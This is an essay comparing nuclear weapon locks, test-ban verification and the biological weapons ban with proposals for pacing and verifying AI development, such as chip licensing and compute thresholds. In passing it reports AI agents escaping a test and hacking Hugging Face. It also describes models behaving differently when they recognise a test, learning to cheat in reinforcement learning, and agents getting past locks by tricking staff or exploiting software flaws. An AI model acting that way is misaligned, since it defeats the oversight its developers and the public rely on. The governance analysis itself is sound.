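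A lock gives no protection if everyone it is meant to stop can open it. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' launch codes to eight zeros. He said that the crews' checklist included making sure the dials showed only zeros, and that this continued until 1977. But in 2014 the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

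Blair's account is somewhat more credible than the Air Force's denial, though no published document settles the matter. He was describing procedures he had carried out himself and had no obvious reason to invent them, while the Air Force denied the specific code without showing what the real one had been. These codes were for launching the missiles and were separate from the PALs inside warheads. The story fits the military's original objection, because a commander who fears that a lock will fail in a war can install it as ordered and still make sure it never prevents a launch.

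### Working out the lag

The lags in the table start in 1957, when sealed weapons removed the protection of separate capsules. Starting from the first bombs in 1945 would add 12 years to each lag.

| Tool | Danger foreseen | Tool ready | Capability first shown | General use | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong and weak links | 1955, when tests for accidental yield began | about 1973 | 1957 | about 1990, in half the stockpile | 33 years |
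| PALs on weapons in Europe | 1958 | 1962 | 1957 | about 1965 | 8 years |
| Coded locks across the arsenal | 1958 | 1962 | 1957 | 1997 | 40 years |

About half the delay in adopting strong links was time spent inventing them. Invention explains very little of the delay with PALs, since a working lock existed five years after the first sealed weapons and 35 years before the last large group of weapons had anything similar. Donnell (2011) acknowledges in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that the weapons builders learned many of their lessons from accidents. They were lucky that those accidents did so little harm.

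### Giving safety devices to rivals

An accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so the United States had a selfish reason to want locks on Soviet weapons. In the early 1960s it shared the basic idea of PALs with Moscow, partly through a Pentagon official's public speech in December 1962.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asked why the United States helped the Soviet Union, and later Russia, but mostly withheld help from China in the 1990s and Pakistan after 2001. The danger of an accident or theft was a reason to help in every case. Ding argues that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons, but later devices were so closely tied to warhead design that sharing them required scientists from both countries to work together in detail, at the risk of giving away secrets. They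 could do that only if they already trusted each other. American and Russian weapons scientists had built that trust by the mid-1990s, but American and Chinese scientists had only just begun to, and accusations of Chinese spying ended their exchanges in 1999.

Four cases can't establish a general rule, and the countries differed in other ways. American officials had a separate objection to helping Pakistan. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains that they feared better locks would make Pakistan confident enough to keep its weapons closer to readiness, which might raise the overall risk.

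RAND applies both points to AI. It recommends that American experts get to know their Chinese counterparts now, because trust may be necessary later. But it advises caution about technical help, since many safety techniques also make AI more useful. A method that trains a model to follow human ratings can teach it any values the raters prefer. A test of whether a model can hack could become training material for hacking, and research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs. An early PAL, by contrast, did not make a bomb more powerful. RAND therefore prefers cooperation on risk management and incident reporting, where the United States could learn from China's experience.

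Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, are somewhat more optimistic about technical work. They also start from the PAL precedent, and conclude that rivals could probably work together on verification methods and shared protocols. They suggest that a technique that reliably stopped a system from copying or improving itself without approval might also be worth sharing, provided it revealed nothing sensitive.

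The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is close to what RAND had in mind, but the relationships behind it may be weak. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, says rivalry has derailed official contact between the two countries on that subject, ten years after they opened a joint centre near Beijing. Experts met there unofficially in July 2026 to keep the conversation going. If Ding is right, such meetings are worth having even when they produce no concrete results, because they could build trust.

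### What AI researchers take from the history

Some AI safety researchers have taken encouragement from Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), a history of these devices and of the accident at Damascus. The United States put coded locks on hundreds of missiles and required two people for many tasks, even though both measures made the weapons a little harder to use in a war. An AI company makes the same kind of tradeoff when it slows a model down to monitor it. A small number of engineers also made a large difference, though hardly anyone outside their field has heard of them.

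The methods that worked inside the bureaucracy are worth copying. Fowler put his warning in a letter, so anyone who ignored it would have been to blame after an explosion. Press coverage of accidents also helped, and some weapons scientists later regretted telling the public so little. But it took nearly 16 years after Fowler's letter to get one missile off alert, whereas an AI company may replace its leading model several times in a year.

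The optimistic reading also depends on someone having the power to order the safety device. Participants at a Washington meeting in February 2026, reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), pointed out that the American government led weapons research and oversaw its safeguards. Private companies lead AI research, so the government has much less direct influence over it. The participants found the nuclear comparison informative but incomplete, and several wanted voluntary limits by companies along with better government testing. Kennedy needed only to sign an order because his government already owned the weapons, but a president who wanted a safety device in every frontier model would probably need a law or the companies' consent.

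It also matters who holds the codes. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of the leading AI companies. Each of them is also one person making decisions that could harm millions of people, although the harm would come later, through whoever misuses a released model. Gibbons finds the comparison helpful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. PALs illustrate her point because they stop a pilot, a general or a thief but not the president. Similarly, a lock on an AI model protects the public from the company's chief executive only if someone outside the company holds one of the keys.

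### Locks on AI chips

The closest AI counterpart to a PAL is a lock on the chips. Under one proposal, called offline licensing, each chip counts its calculations and stops, or slows down, when it reaches the number its licence allows. The owner then needs a new licence, which a regulator or the manufacturer signs with a secret cryptographic key. A smuggled chip would soon become useless, and a company that broke the rules would get no more licences. A simpler proposal, in a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location.

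The length of a licence matters a great deal. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's widely used H100, might manage 40 per cent of that in a real training run. A thousand such chips would need 10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach the 10²⁴ operations at which MIRI's draft treaty would make training illegal. Monthly licences would be barely short enough to stop such a run. Ten thousand chips would finish in three days, so they could complete about ten such runs on a monthly licence before anyone could refuse to renew it.

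Locks could spread through the world's chips much faster than they did through the nuclear arsenal, where warheads stay in service for thirty years. If total computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, the unlocked share would fall to half after one year and an eighth after three, even if nobody retired an old chip. But chip owners may want to break the locks, and they would have years to try. In August 2025 Nvidia argued against such features, saying that a built-in way to switch off a chip would give hackers a single point to attack. The generals raised a similar objection to PALs, and it is serious when hospitals and power companies depend on the same chips.

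### A bomb does not try to open its lock

Walske could specify what he wanted to prevent, a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT before anyone had given the order, and everyone could agree on it. A warhead can also serve its owner's purpose while sitting unexploded in a bunker for thirty years. An AI model is useful only while it is running, so its owner wants it to be safe and active at the same time. Requiring a model to be switched off is easy to specify, but it gives up the model's benefits and has to apply to every copy. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, observe that Cold War risk analyses established thresholds that people still use to judge dangerous systems, while governments have not agreed on any for AI. Engineers can't design to a limit of one in a million until someone defines the event it applies to.

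Strong links also rely on accidents such as fires and plane crashes being unable to search for the code. A pattern with 17 million possibilities is ample protection against stray electricity, but it would be poor protection against an AI agent that could find the code in a file, trick an employee into supplying it, or use a software flaw to avoid needing it. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test in July 2026 were pursuing a task that the barrier obstructed. Testing has the same problem. A warhead burns in a test furnace much as it would in a crash, so thousands of trials provide reliable evidence about the next accident, but a model that can recognise a test may behave differently when the test is over.

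Locks against people are a better precedent, since people do search for codes. The designers of permissive action links had to consider a thief with tools, skill and plenty of time. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts, and engineers buried the lock deep enough that someone trying to bypass it would probably ruin the weapon. An AI developer could similarly encrypt a model so that it runs only on chips that hold the key, which would make copied files useless to a thief. This protects the model from outsiders, but if the danger comes from the model itself, the lock has to go somewhere the model can't reach or alter, such as in the chips, the network connections or the power supply. People who don't depend on the model's advice also have to hold the keys.

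Such a lock could stop a dangerous system if its owners noticed the danger in time, but it would not make the system pursue the right goals. Weapons engineers have no experience with that problem, because bombs don't have goals.

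## Building the means to verify a nuclear test ban, 1958–1996

Governments can fit locks to their own weapons, but they can limit a rival's weapons only by agreement, and they want to be able to check that the rival is complying. Work on how to verify a nuclear test ban began almost forty years before governments agreed on a complete one. In 1958 seismology, the study of earthquakes, was a small academic field with a patchwork of instruments. By about 1970 seismologists could identify an underground explosion of a few kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) from another continent. The complete ban, agreed in 1996, has still not come into force.

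### The Geneva experts and their single explosion

Fallout from Castle Bravo in 1954 turned nuclear testing into a public issue. On 1 July 1958, scientists from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to work out whether a test ban could be verified.

The experts had little trouble working out how to detect explosions in the air, which send out pressure waves and leave radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. Shaking may be the only sign of an underground explosion that outsiders can detect, and earthquakes also shake the ground. The experts had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier, conducted in Nevada the previous September. They estimated that about 170 stations on land and ten ships could identify most explosions of 5 kilotons or more. Between 20 and 100 earthquakes of equivalent size each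 year would still be indistinguishable from explosions, and inspectors could visit some of the sites.

As soon as the experts had reported, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate. But in October, before the talks opened, the United States set off several more underground explosions, which produced weaker signals than the experts had expected from the Rainier test. American scientists concluded that the Geneva network would monitor 20-kiloton explosions only about as well as the experts had promised for 5-kiloton ones. Soviet delegates at first refused to discuss the new data.

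Then Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, had to explain to Soviet scientists how they might cheat. Within about a year of the Geneva report, the American government was no longer convinced by the experts' estimate, which rested on a single explosion.

### How to detect and size a distant explosion

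An explosion sends out compression waves that travel down through the Earth and come up again thousands of kilometres away. The ground there may move by only a few millionths of a millimetre. Seismologists compare the arrival times at several stations to find where the waves started, and then calculate a magnitude:

*m*_b = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *Q*

Here *A* is how far the ground moves, *T* is the period of the wave (about a second), and *Q* corrects for the distance and depth of the source. One step up in magnitude means ten times as much ground movement.

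The next task is to rule out an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the first movement at every station should be a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and some stations record a pull instead. The Geneva experts relied on this difference, but in a weak signal the first movement disappears into the background noise. During the 1960s seismologists developed a better method, which compares the strength of two kinds of wave. An earthquake usually moves a larger area of rock more slowly than an explosion does, so it makes stronger slow waves along the Earth's surface for compression waves of the same strength. Seismologists can also rule out an explosion if the source is 50 kilometres down, because nobody can dig a test chamber that deep.

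To estimate the yield, seismologists need a formula fitted to explosions of known size. Frode Ringdal, Peter Marshall and Ralph Alewine published one in 1992 for the main Soviet test site, in the hard rock of eastern Kazakhstan:

*m*_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. For 1 kiloton the logarithm is zero and the magnitude is 4.45. For 150 kilotons it is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 = 6.08.

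The rock under Nevada is warmer and absorbs more of the seismic waves. A similar formula for hard rock there, 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*, gives magnitudes of 3.92 for 1 kiloton and 5.68 for 150 kilotons. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a 150-kiloton Soviet explosion would estimate its yield at about 460 kilotons. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken a 150-kiloton limit, partly because American officials had corrected too little for this difference.

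A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes and melts its surroundings. In a large enough cavity, like Latter's, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less energy goes into seismic waves. The United States tested this in a salt dome in Mississippi. A 5.3-kiloton explosion in 1964 left a cavity about 34 metres across, and a 0.38-kiloton explosion inside it in 1966 produced seismic waves about 70 times weaker than it would have in solid salt.

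A factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ 70 = 1.85. The table applies this reduction to the Kazakhstan formula, for an assumed cavity in salt about a kilometre underground.

| Yield | Magnitude in solid rock | Magnitude if muffled | Width of cavity needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 2.60 | about 50 metres |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | 4.23 | about 270 metres |

Putting a magnitude of 2.60 into the formula would give a yield of three or four tons of TNT instead of a thousand. The explosion would also be much harder to notice, because earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. About 70 times as many earthquakes occur at the magnitude of a muffled kiloton as at that of an unmuffled one. But the cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, reaching nearly ten million cubic metres for 150 kilotons, so muffling is a realistic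 way to cheat only with small bombs.

### Project Vela

A panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner reviewed the disappointing results from Nevada and recommended a large research programme. In September 1959 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency started Project Vela. One branch paid for seismology, and two others worked on detecting explosions at high altitude and in space. American government spending on seismology rose about thirtyfold in two years.

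Vela spent much of its money supplying about 120 stations in some 60 countries with identical seismometers and accurate clocks. Any scientist could get copies of the records, and researchers used them to show that earthquakes follow narrow belts, which helped establish that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates. Seismologists therefore had reasons to join the programme even if they did not care about a treaty.

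Vela also paid for arrays of seismometers. When a computer lines up and adds the recordings from *n* seismometers, the signal grows *n* times but random noise grows only √*n* times. An array in Montana had 525 seismometers, which could in principle improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √525, or about 23.

The United States launched the first two Vela satellites on 17 October 1963, a week after a ban on nuclear tests in space took effect. In September 1979 a later Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans that looked like a nuclear explosion. Even with the satellite's data, American intelligence agencies and a White House panel disagreed about the cause, and the United States never formally accused anyone.

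### What better instruments changed

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning all underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which it thought corresponded to a yield of about 20 kilotons. By a 1992 formula, an explosion of that magnitude in Kazakhstan's hard rock has a yield of only 2.5 kilotons, so the limit would have been far stricter than either side knew. The Soviet Union was willing to accept it if both sides also temporarily suspended smaller tests. On 1 May it shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit where the leaders might have settled the matter collapsed.

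The main dispute after that was over inspections on Soviet soil. The United States at first wanted about 20 a year. By 1962 Vela's researchers had found that distant stations worked better than the Americans had assumed, and that fewer Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. The Kennedy administration lowered its demand to between eight and ten, and then to seven, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three.

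Research had closed most of the gap between the American and Soviet positions on inspections, but no seismologist could show that seven inspections would deter cheating and three would not. Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve fewer than seven, and Khrushchev regarded inspection as spying. In July 1963 they settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Negotiators finished the text in less than two weeks. Governments then carried out more than a thousand tests underground.

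The next limit came in 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismologists could by then detect far smaller explosions, so instruments had little to do with the choice of limit. The 150-kiloton limit left room for most of the weapons the two governments wanted to develop. They didn't ratify the treaty until 1990, two years after each had measured an explosion at the other's test site.

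Some scientists kept preparing for a complete test ban even when no government was negotiating one. From 1976, an international group of seismologists attached to the disarmament conference in Geneva designed a network for exchanging data. They ran large trials in 1984 and 1991 and began another in 1995. Governments had a working prototype when they started negotiating in 1994, after the Cold War, and they finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in under three years.

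The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations. Some detect waves in the ground, the sea and the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. In October 2006, when the network was little more than half built, more than 20 stations recorded North Korea's first test at magnitude 4.1. The Kazakhstan formula gives a yield of about a third of a kiloton for that magnitude, a fifteenth of the smallest yield the Geneva experts had hoped to identify. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon from the explosion.

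Even so, the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that a country could still hide small tests, and that the US might need tests to keep its own weapons reliable. Better detection could answer only the first objection. The treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including Russia's, which it withdrew in 2023.

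The treaty's monitoring network has to detect contained underground tests, the first of which was Rainier in 1957. The Geneva experts described the problem in usable detail in 1958, and by about 1970 seismologists had a tool that worked above a few kilotons. The network began distributing data to all signatories in 2000, 43 years after Rainier and about thirty years after the tool was ready. For most of those 43 years, the superpowers monitored each other with their own instruments.

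### Checking AI agreements through chips

AI governance researchers have studied this record for clues to what governments might one day agree on. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how compliance was verified under test bans, limits on American and Soviet missiles, and treaties to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In each of these three areas, the strongest verification system that governments put into wide use has had no known major failure. Weaker early versions failed, most seriously when international inspectors focused on declared nuclear plants and missed secret ones.

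That record is encouraging but thin. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations, all of which the strongest systems detected. If there were three, a system with only a 37 per cent chance of catching each would still have caught all three about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The record also excludes any violations that went undetected.

Baker considers only AI training that uses very large numbers of specialized chips, and checks that rely on mechanisms built into those chips. He gives two examples of rules that governments might want to check compliance with. One would stop a model's training once its hacking ability reached a set level on an objective test. The other would require certain safety training for any large model in an autonomous weapon.

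He builds on a scheme by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. Each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would later pick chips at random and read the fingerprints, and the owner would have to produce training records that matched them. Inspectors could rerun small parts of the training to check that the records were genuine, ideally without taking the model or its data away.

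Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations. At the chip speed used earlier for offline licences (10¹⁵ operations a second, 40 per cent of it achieved), about 32,000 chips could do this in 90 days. If a country has ten million such chips, inspectors would need to check about 940 of them (3 × 10,000,000 / 32,000) to have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that took part. Checking that many is manageable, provided the country has not hidden the chips in a data centre nobody knows about.

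Much of this technology still needs development. Baker's main conclusion is that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those governments overcame for nuclear weapons. Companies will fear for their secrets, but the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. He also expects the direct costs of inspection to be roughly similar to, or lower than, those governments accept for nuclear plants. To prepare, he asks for inspection methods that protect secrets at an acceptable price, and a limited first system whose powers governments could quickly extend.

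The nuclear examples give some idea of how long it takes to develop verification. Vela took about ten years to produce good methods for identifying underground tests. After inspectors learned in 1991 how close Iraq had come to a bomb, governments took six years to agree on a model for stronger inspections. The superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles in 1987 and of long-range ones in 1991. Technical work on AI chips could go faster, since AI systems can help with it, but governments and companies would still have to negotiate access.

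In 2025 Baker and four colleagues published a longer study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which adds ways to check compliance without relying on the chips' own features. These could include monitoring devices attached to the chips and measures that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. Together these make six largely independent layers, so anyone cheating would have to get past several at once. But some of the devices don't exist yet, and others haven't been rigorously tested.

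### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's proposals

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the escape of the company's agents in July 2026 was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that the world might have to pace AI development so that society could adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies, including some senior executives, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

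The open letter from frontier lab employees, which had 1,224 signatures, argues that the world may need "the option to buy time", that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist. The passage reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

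In 1959, Berkner's panel made much the same request as the letter, asking for research into how to verify an agreement that nobody had yet reached. Within months, the resulting programme, Vela, had an agency and a budget. The letter has produced less so far. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement by December.

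Amodei's proposals of 30 November include evaluators inside the companies, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one, and a government power to block a training run or a release. Anthropic has already let evaluators in and adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Outsiders can't fully check the evaluators' first results the way they could check seismic evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't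 see. By contrast, a seismologist anywhere in the world could compare the American account of a Soviet test with the records of a local station.

Test-ban monitoring also worked without the tester's permission, because exploding a large bomb shakes the ground in other countries. AI training sends out no such signal, so AI verification is more like the on-site inspections that Kennedy and Khrushchev failed to agree on than like the seismic network.

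### How fast a compute threshold erodes

A one-kiloton explosion released the same energy in 1996 as in 1958 and could do the same damage. Seismologists could therefore take nearly forty years to improve their instruments.

Most proposals for AI use the amount of computation in a training run as their measure, which is attractive because chips can be counted and operations are exactly defined. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

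The disclosure matters for existing rules as well as future treaties, because legislators had treated 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a frontier model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based on that number alone had failed to cover the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

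Lowering the threshold once won't help for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become six times as efficient every year. At that rate, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/6ᵗ after *t* years. The table starts with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and keeps the chips the same.

| Years since the rule | Operations needed for what took 10²⁶ at the start | Chips needed to do that in 90 days | What a run at the threshold is worth, in operations at the start |
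| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

The equivalent for the 150-kiloton limit would have been to permit bombs of 900 kilotons a year later and 5.4 megatons a year after that. With progress of sixfold a year, cutting the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ offsets about 15 months of progress (ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years). Legislators would have to halve the threshold about every four and a half months to keep covering the same capability.

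The inspectors' job gets harder at the same rate. In the country with ten million chips, they must at first sample 940 for a good chance of catching a forbidden run. Two years later the run needs only 890 chips, so they must sample about 34,000. A few hundred chips are also much easier to hide. The effect may be somewhat smaller than the table shows, because some improvements in algorithms only help very large runs.

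backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a gloomy conclusion. Some plans for an international slowdown assume that inspectors can monitor every cluster of chips large enough to be dangerous. If frontier models need less computation than people thought, small clusters outside any monitoring system may soon be enough, or may be already. Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that Anthropic had only said "most" of its models, so its strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. That is a fair reading, but it would delay the problem by months.

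Counting chips remains useful. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a developer with a hundred times as many chips as its rivals can try far more ideas. Baker suggested in 2023 that a threshold should fall as algorithms improve, although every cut would subject more companies to inspection.

### Measuring the model or the research instead

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure more closely tied to capability. Developers first train a model to predict text, and its *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. This can also be expressed as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a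 milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

A limit on loss wouldn't weaken as algorithms improve, because better algorithms reduce the loss itself. It would also have reflected the recent acceleration. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

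But loss doesn't measure the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would give companies a strong reason to focus on that stage, which is where models learn to cheat, according to the sources inside Anthropic and OpenAI. This would be like testing a bomb in a cavity, which reduces how much of the explosion the instruments record but not its power.

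A developer could also cheat on the measurement directly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text very badly and so appear weak. They still think a limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) works out one of those other ways in detail, which is to limit the share of its chips that a company devotes to making AI more capable. The company would log every job, recording who started it, which chips and data it used, and how long it ran. Software and people would then sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, safety research and capabilities research. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside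 auditor would check them. In the paper's example, a company slows down by cutting capabilities research from 66 per cent of its compute to 20 per cent and using more to serve customers. The same logs could verify a waiting period like Amodei's.

Dean and Larsen admit that a company under pressure could defeat the basic version, for instance by renting chips elsewhere or labelling capabilities research as something else. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. The hardest part is sorting the research, because much of it makes a model both safer and more capable. Seismologists had a similar problem telling earthquakes from nuclear tests, although nobody was trying to disguise the earthquakes.

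This limit would also weaken over time, though more slowly. Cutting capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of compute divides its compute by 3.3. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, the remaining fifth could do as much as the original two-thirds after eight months (ln 3.3 / ln 6 ≈ 0.67 years). Algorithms probably wouldn't improve that fast, since the experiments that produce better ones also need chips, but the share of compute would have to keep falling to keep progress slow.

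Anthropic has begun publishing figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of its AI research that AI does, how well people can oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. Starting with voluntary figures fits Baker's advice to build an incomplete system first. The seismologists in Geneva also began voluntarily, exchanging data for years before any treaty required it.

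### Objections to the tools and to the pace

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies are asking for rules that will shut out smaller ones. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models businesses are developing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that other critics share this fear and expect startups and open-source developers to struggle with any complicated certification process.

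The point about costs is right. A $5 million audit would be trivial for a company with sales of $50 billion but would take half the budget of a startup that spends $10 million a year. In reply to an earlier version of this criticism, Fortune (2026) said that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it doesn't show that small firms do well in those industries.

The usual answer to the charge is to exempt small developers with a threshold, as Anthropic's proposal for large developers would. McCandlish also expects the lower limit of 10²⁵ to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently and so has more of them between the old and new limits. That is some evidence against the charge, though a company can sincerely want a rule and still profit from it.

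However, as thresholds erode, regulators have to lower them to keep covering the same capability, until they reach the small developers Sacks wants to protect. If regulators exempt those developers whatever their models can do, capable models will escape oversight. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates already worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. It might be better to vary the burden with what a model can do, so that most small models need only a cheap test, and to have the government pay for the evaluators, as the United States paid for seismologists' instruments under Vela.

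Olle Häggström has the opposite complaint. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI begins to improve itself. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total, and even the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for a law would add only 12 to 18 months.

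Amodei responds to calls for a full stop by arguing that it is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Feasibility depends partly on whether countries could verify a stop, so the tools in the July letter would be useful to Häggström as well as to Amodei. But research on verification can become a reason to delay a decision. American officials spent the early 1960s waiting for better seismology while both superpowers kept developing weapons, and the inspections the two countries could not agree on would have covered only the smallest tests.

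## The biological weapons ban and the recombinant DNA rules of the 1970s

Governments banned all biological weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 without waiting for better verification, and the treaty provided no inspectors or other way to detect a breach. It took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after biologists meeting at Asilomar, in California, agreed on safety rules for moving genes between species. The treaty and the laboratory rules both covered this new science. Scientists largely followed the rules, even where nobody could enforce them. But the Soviet Union, which had helped to draft the treaty, began breaking it before it took effect.

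### A treaty without inspectors

The United States had a working biological arsenal in 1969. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, writes that the military had accepted seven agents for use and that plants such as the one at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could produce 650 tons a month. On 25 November President Nixon gave up the arsenal. He said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", limited research to defence, and backed a British draft treaty that only Canada had supported until then (Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, he signed the resulting convention on 10 April 1972.

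The convention forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins in types or amounts that they can't justify for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. So whether a factory is legal depends on what its owner intends to do with it. The consultants who planned the control of atomic energy in 1946 had tried to avoid having to judge intent by proposing that any uranium mine outside the international Authority be a violation. No such rule was possible for biology, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons, and every country needs vaccines. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

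### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

According to Davis, Soviet leaders did not believe the Americans would be foolish enough to abandon a weapon that worked, and thought the treaty worthless. Andrei Sakharov later guessed that Stalin would have reacted in much the same way if the United States had suspended work on the hydrogen bomb.

In 1973 and 1974 the Politburo set up Biopreparat, a weapons organization disguised as a civilian biotechnology industry. It grew to 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 people, and civilian work never much exceeded 15 per cent of the activity at any site. The Defence Ministry's own plants probably employed another 15,000. Yuri Ovchinnikov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, saw genetic engineering as a source of better weapons and a way around arms control, since the Soviets could hide the work inside the pharmaceutical industry. Davis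 calls the effort to engineer more effective germs very successful and says missiles carrying plague were available for launch before 1985.

The clearest warning came in April 1979, when anthrax spores accidentally escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Workers there had already raised concerns about airborne spores, clogged filters and neglected maintenance, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. American officials suspected a breach of the convention but couldn't prove it, and experts disagreed for years about the cause. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

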